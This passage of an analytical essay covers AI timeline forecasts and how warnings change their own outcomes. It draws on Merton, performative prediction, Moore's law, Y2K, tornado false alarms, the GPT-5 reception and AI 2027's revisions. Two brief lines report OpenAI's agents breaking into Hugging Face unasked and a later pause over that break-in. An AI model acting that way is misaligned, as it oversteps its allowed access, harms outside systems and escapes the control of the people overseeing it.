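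Forecasters who disagree about the date can still agree on whether to act now. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of an explosive acceleration in AI before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both thought that governments needed a workable plan in either case. In the two-period model, both estimates exceed the basic threshold of 17%, so both forecasters would act now. If a good emergency response raised the threshold to 29%, only Erdil would wait. Improving the emergency response could therefore make their disagreement matter more, because it gives the person with the longer timeline a reason to wait.

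Mowshowitz similarly considers any plan for AI a bad one if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything important will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. An organisation that signs only ten-year contracts fails the first test, and one that spends its whole budget by next December fails the second, even if its forecast was reasonable.

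## How warnings change their own outcomes, and what missed dates do to later ones

The calculations so far assume that publishing a forecast does not change the chance of the event. This is true of frost but may not be true of a technology, because the people who hear the forecast include those who build, fund and regulate the technology.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton gives the example of a sound bank that fails in 1932 because its depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and all try to withdraw their money. He also describes two countries that think war between them is inevitable and arm against each other until it breaks out. In both examples, people make a false belief true by acting on it. Whoever spread the belief can then point to the outcome as proof of having been right, and Merton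 calls the result a "reign of error".

Merton mentions the opposite case only in a footnote. A self-defeating forecast, which he calls a "suicidal prophecy", changes people's behaviour so that the predicted event doesn't happen. A radio warning of a traffic jam can keep a road clear if enough drivers take another route.

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) attributes the difference to how people respond to each other. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run, while "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a jam. AI companies are trackers if they speed up because they expect their rivals to. A government is a hermit if it neglects safety research because it expects other governments to pay for it.

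### How a forecast can stay accurate after people react

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people may react to them in ways that make them wrong. Two 1954 papers showed that such reactions do not necessarily make accurate forecasts impossible. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon considered election polls in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects*.

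Suppose a forecaster announces a probability *f* for an event, and the event's true probability after everyone has reacted is *R*(*f*). The announcement is accurate if *R*(*f*) = *f*, in which case mathematicians call *f* a fixed point. An announcement of 0% can't be too high, and an announcement of 100% can't be too low. So if *R*(*f*) changes without jumps as *f* rises from 0% to 100%, at least one announcement must be accurate.

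Two hypothetical warnings about a dangerous capability show how little this guarantees. The first deters people from building the capability, so the true probability is 0.6 − 0.5*f*. The second makes them race to build it, so the true probability is 0.2 + 0.5*f*.

| Announced probability | True probability if the warning deters | True probability if the warning starts a race |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 20% |
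| 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 60% |

The accurate announcement is 40% in both cases. Compared with announcing 0%, it cuts the danger by 20 percentage points in one case and raises it by 20 in the other. A scorer who checked only whether such forecasts came true 40% of the time would rate both forecasters perfectly calibrated. Perdomo (2025) proves more generally, in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, that forecasts can match outcomes perfectly and still be undesirable.

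The accurate number also depends on the forecaster's credibility. If half the audience ignores the warning, each reaction is half as strong, and the accurate number becomes 48% for the warning that deters and 27% for the one that starts a race. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know in advance how much people will believe the forecast, but nobody who publishes an AI timeline knows this.

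Sometimes no single announcement is accurate. Suppose a government will act if the announced probability is at least 30%, and action cuts the true probability from 50% to 10%. Any announcement below 30% is then too low, and any other is too high. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that accurate public forecasts may not exist even in well-behaved models of an economy, unless the forecasts use only a very narrow class of data. Perdomo gets around such problems by letting the forecaster randomise. If the forecaster tossed a coin to choose between 29.9% and 30.1%, the event would happen 30% of the time, but a minister could hardly make good use of a number chosen by coin toss.

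Where a fixed point exists, a forecaster may find it by trial and error. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges high interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. The bank can repeatedly update its model with the latest results. In the example of the warning that deters, a forecaster who announced 60% would find that the true probability was 30%. Announcing 30% would then raise it to 45%, and announcing 45% would lower it to 37.5%, with the error halving each time. The errors would grow instead if each extra point announced changed the true probability by more than a point. This method suits a bank, which can learn from thousands of loans, but not a forecast of AGI's first arrival, which can happen only once.

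Rewarding forecasters for accuracy can give them a reason to misreport. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that when forecasts influence outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score is generally not the one the forecaster believes. In the race example, announcing the accurate 40% gives an expected Brier score of 0.24. Announcing 0% gives a better score of 0.20, because it lowers the true probability to 20% and so makes the outcome easier to predict. The forecaster would be deliberately wrong, though in this example the false forecast also makes people safer.

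### Moore's law as a schedule

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for ten years, a rise of about a thousandfold. In 1975 he revised the rate to about every two years, and the industry roughly kept that pace for decades.

Moore's forecast stayed credible partly because companies planned around it. Making a better chip takes new printing machines, materials and design software, usually from different firms. These suppliers need to finish at about the same time, because one that is two years early has no customers and one that is two years late loses them to a competitor. From the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps of what each part of the process would need to achieve and when. Each firm invested because it expected the others to, and this investment helped produce the progress Moore had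 forecast.

But belief alone could not make the chips work. The whole industry knew that Intel planned to sell its 10-nanometre chips around 2016, yet Intel did not produce them in large numbers until 2019. It is hard to say how much the forecast added, because no comparable chip industry worked without one. Competition would have driven much of the progress anyway, and coordination probably helped most where several suppliers had to be ready at once.

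### Do short AI timelines speed up AI?

The forecast *AI 2027* has two endings, and in one of them AI kills nearly everyone. Its authors tried to make the scenario accurate, but they also hoped it would help people avoid that danger. Critics worry that such forecasts increase the danger instead, because a company or government that expects AGI soon may hurry to build it first.

The origins of OpenAI offer some evidence for this. In a May 2015 email that later became public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that if people were going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about AI, had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.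 Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but he was also describing a decision he had helped to make. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a June 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, similarly suggests that a group training people to reason about such risks helped inspire Musk to create OpenAI.

These accounts explain why people started companies, but they give little evidence about whether later forecasts made those companies go faster. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Some people in AI safety criticised it for encouraging an arms race. Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund based on his views, so his forecast did send money towards AI, but the fund was tiny compared with what technology companies were already spending on data centres. Fear of a rival's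 progress has raised public spending before, as it did after Japan announced its Fifth Generation project. The charge that warnings speed up AI development is therefore plausible, and fairly well supported for OpenAI's founding, but nobody has measured how much published timelines have contributed.

A forecast that speeds up a technology can still leave people better prepared. If it brings a capability forward by three months but persuades a government to start preparing a year earlier, the government gains nine months of preparation. If the government ignores the forecast, everyone has three months less to prepare. This is uncomfortable for people who publish AI timelines, because in 2026 governments acted mostly on demonstrations and incidents, while companies can respond to a forecast almost at once.

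### Why a successful warning looks like a false alarm

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Engineers warned that this might disrupt banks, power stations and hospitals. Governments and companies spent several years and, by one common estimate, $300–600 billion on repairs. Few serious failures occurred when 2000 arrived, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the experts had exaggerated.

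A quiet New Year's Day is weak evidence about whether the danger had been serious. Suppose someone initially thought there was a 50% chance that it was serious and a 50% chance that it was trivial. A quiet day was certain if the danger was trivial, and perhaps 90% likely if it was serious and engineers had repaired the important systems. After a quiet day, that person's estimate that the danger had been serious should fall only to about 47%. People who concluded that the experts had raised a false alarm were ignoring the repairs, while those who took the quiet as proof of success assumed that the repairs had been necessary.

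Places that made few repairs provide better evidence of whether the Y2K danger was serious. The economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done little also had few serious problems. He argued that in many cases waiting for systems to fail and then repairing them would have been cheaper. If a country that made no repairs had only a 20% chance of a quiet New Year when the danger was serious, and was certain to have one otherwise, a quiet New Year there would lower a 50% belief that the danger was serious to 17%.

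That comparison is too favourable to the sceptics, because the unprepared countries used many of the same programs, which American and European suppliers had already corrected, and often depended less on computers. The US Senate's special committee on the problem called its final report, in February 2000, *Crisis Averted*, but it had spent years urging people to act and so had an interest in that conclusion. The fault was certainly real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that miscalculated mothers' ages gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results about their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

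Both sides are probably right about different systems. Engineers had good reason to repair a bank's central records in advance, since a failure there could spread before anyone corrected it. They had less reason to spend heavily on an office computer that someone could fix on 2 January. Each system needed its own threshold under the cost-loss rule, but organisations often found it easier to announce that all their equipment was ready.

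### What false alarms do to later warnings

People who have heard false alarms may ignore the next warning. Most of the good evidence on this comes from weather warnings. Researchers usually report the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by an event, which has been about 75% for American tornado warnings. The ratio can be high even when the false-alarm rate is low. The official's source in the earlier examples had a false-alarm rate of 10% and a false-alarm ratio of about 86%.

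In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, controlling for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they struck. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher. The pattern held whether they calculated the ratio over larger or smaller areas and longer or shorter periods. But they had no data on who took shelter, so something else about areas with many false alarms could explain part of the difference.

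Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) studied behaviour more directly in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* by asking people how they had responded to warnings. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action, which supports Simmons and Sutter. Oddly, a county's actual ratio did not predict what its residents thought the ratio was. People may have picked up the habit of not responding from their neighbours without keeping count of false alarms, or the counties may have differed in some way the researchers missed.

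*Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), by JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues, contradicts both studies. In four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act. The two survey studies relied on what people said they did, which is weaker evidence than casualties, but the casualty study had no data on decisions. A harmful effect from false alarms seems more likely than not, but its size is very uncertain.

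Experiments can isolate the effect because the researcher controls the number of false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had participants decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. Salting had a cost, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a large penalty. The share of false alarms in the advice varied by group. Both very high and very low shares led to worse decisions. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly improve participants' decisions or their willingness to follow the advice, but telling them the probability of freezing improved both.

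This matters for a source that is thinking of warning less often to protect its reputation. If the official acts on every warning from the ordinary source, the average cost is 0.39. If past false alarms make the official ignore a quarter of the warnings, the cost rises to 0.49. Suppose the source becomes stricter, so that it catches only 60% of true cases but gives a false alarm in only 4% of the others. About 77% of its warnings would still be false. The cost would fall to 0.42 if this restored the official's full trust, but rise to 0.52 if trust did not recover. LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggest that such a small improvement might not restore trust, and that the source would do better to keep warning and give probabilities.

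Forecasters can also lose trust by missing an event, so staying quiet doesn't necessarily protect their reputation. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought their local tornado warnings were inaccurate, whether because of false alarms or missed tornadoes, trusted the weather service less and were less inclined to act on a hypothetical warning.

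Weather research is only a rough guide to technology timelines. A tornado warning comes from one agency and proves right or wrong within an hour, so people can learn how reliable the agency is. AI timelines come from companies, campaigners and researchers who often disagree, and their dates are years away. A listener who treats these groups as one source may blame a careful forecaster for a chief executive's exaggeration.

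### GPT-5 and the dismissal of imminent AGI

Something similar happened in Washington in August 2025. Altman had written in January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. On 7 August, OpenAI released GPT-5, its first model in more than two years with a new whole number in its name. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, contrasts Altman's January statement with his view later in August that "AGI" was not a useful term.

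The release of GPT-5 disappointed many people. The University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5 has AI just plateaued* calls Altman's arguments that it was a significant step towards AGI "remarkably unspectacular", because they amounted to better code, fewer false statements and better attention to instructions. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* agrees that OpenAI botched and overhyped the release, but says that at least two of the three models released under the GPT-5 name were the best of their kind. It warns that officials in Washington might wrongly conclude that progress towards AGI had stalled.

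Two days after the release, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his reasons. He said the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, he said, the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were becoming specialised. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* reports that another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "now effectively proven wrong".

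Sacks had a reasonable point about competition, since no company had pulled far ahead. But this was poor evidence about dates, because *AI 2027* put the take-off in 2027, so its absence in August 2025 was what the scenario predicted. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that he also said AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. Eleven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to. Sacks did add that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", which Krishnan's "proven wrong" leaves out.

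GPT-5 itself was better evidence, though people disagreed about how much it should change anyone's mind. Yadav's *Notes and updates on GPT-5* records a dispute in which one side argued that if this was the best OpenAI could do after so much time and money, it had failed to build anything much larger than GPT-4. The other side replied that OpenAI had better unreleased models, and that the computing power for a much larger one did not yet exist. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* quotes a further objection that people were reacting to a name, since OpenAI could have called an earlier model GPT-5 or kept the name for an unreleased one that had achieved a gold-medal score in a mathematics olympiad.

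Suppose an official thought there was a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, and that GPT-5 was 40% likely to disappoint if AGI was coming by then and 70% likely to disappoint if it wasn't. When GPT-5 disappointed, the official should have lowered the 30% estimate to about 20%. An official who would prepare for that date only if the chance was at least 25% should then have stopped, while one with a threshold of 5% should have continued, and both should have kept the question open.

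By late 2026, most of the forecasts made in 2025 had turned out to predict progress that was too slow, and the White House had a Super Intelligence Force. These events show that one product launch was a bad reason to stop asking whether AGI was imminent, though they don't show that it was imminent in August 2025.

### AI 2027's moving dates

In 2025, forecasters also moved their dates later. When a commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* asked whether the timeline in *AI 2027* had been chosen to frighten people, one of its authors replied that it had been an honest estimate. The author now gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028, about a year later than the date they had given a year earlier. By around the end of 2025, the team didn't expect fully autonomous coding until the early 2030s.

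Kokotajlo's forecast then moved earlier by several years. In August 2026 he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and that is a harder capability than autonomous coding. The team revised its forecast again in November after METR's report on Anthropic.

A change to a forecast date is suspicious mainly if someone could have predicted its direction. A forecaster who says "five years away" every year for 20 years has made a mistake that an outsider could have corrected. The *AI 2027* team's dates have moved both earlier and later, so they don't fit that pattern.

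They could still be overreacting to the latest news. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) give a test for this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. On average, the squared changes in a forecaster's probability should add up to the fall in uncertainty over the same period, measured by *p*(1 − *p*). If someone goes from 50% to 30% and then to 60%, the squared changes add up to 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, but their uncertainty has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.24. One such swing can easily be a sensible response to surprising evidence, but several in a row would suggest that the forecaster gives too much weight to each new result. The *AI 2027* team has published too few revisions to tell which is true of them.

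### Agreeing in advance on what counts as failure

To stop forecasters from explaining away every failed prediction, *Consider chilling out in 2028* asks people worried about AI to reconsider their whole approach if the world in January 2028 "feels basically like it does today". The post compares this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically if its price falls to a set level. It makes sense to decide beforehand because by 2028 people will have careers and friendships that depend on what they conclude.

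Commenters objected to the date. One said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032–2037 the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would be evidence against few of their forecasts. Another suggested 2032 or 2034, because companies will probably be unable to keep increasing computing power so fast after about 2030, which would be a specific reason to expect slower progress if AGI had not arrived by then. If companies have not started to build 5-gigawatt training systems by 2027 or 2028, the slowdown may have come sooner.

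The disagreement arose partly because the most alarming forecasts spread furthest. One commenter thought it reasonable to focus on early dates, since those require action now, but expected many people to think forecasters had confidently predicted them. When those dates pass, they will feel misled even by forecasters who gave 2028 a probability of 20%.

Sceptics can set tests for themselves too. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* gives a date on which anyone can check its main claim. Sacks and Krishnan, by contrast, did not say what would change their minds. One of the paper's arguments is that some well-known people who now predict AGI soon have made similar predictions before and been wrong. Those failed predictions, like any missed date, count mainly against the people who were confident in them.

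Even with a fixed date, people still can't tell a false alarm from a successful warning. The LessWrong post notes that if the *AI 2027* scenario fails, its supporters could say it failed because so many people read it, and then carry on exactly as before. The post asks what differences people should expect to see if the warning worked and if it was a false alarm.

If progress falls behind the scenario because companies postponed training runs after reading such forecasts, there should be records of those decisions. If it falls behind because larger models stopped improving, the companies' test results should show that. The scenario's authors estimated that events were somewhat behind it in August 2026, but its supporters can't credit the delay to the warning without records of such decisions. When OpenAI paused some of its work that summer, the main reasons it gave were a break-in and the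 abilities of its own model.
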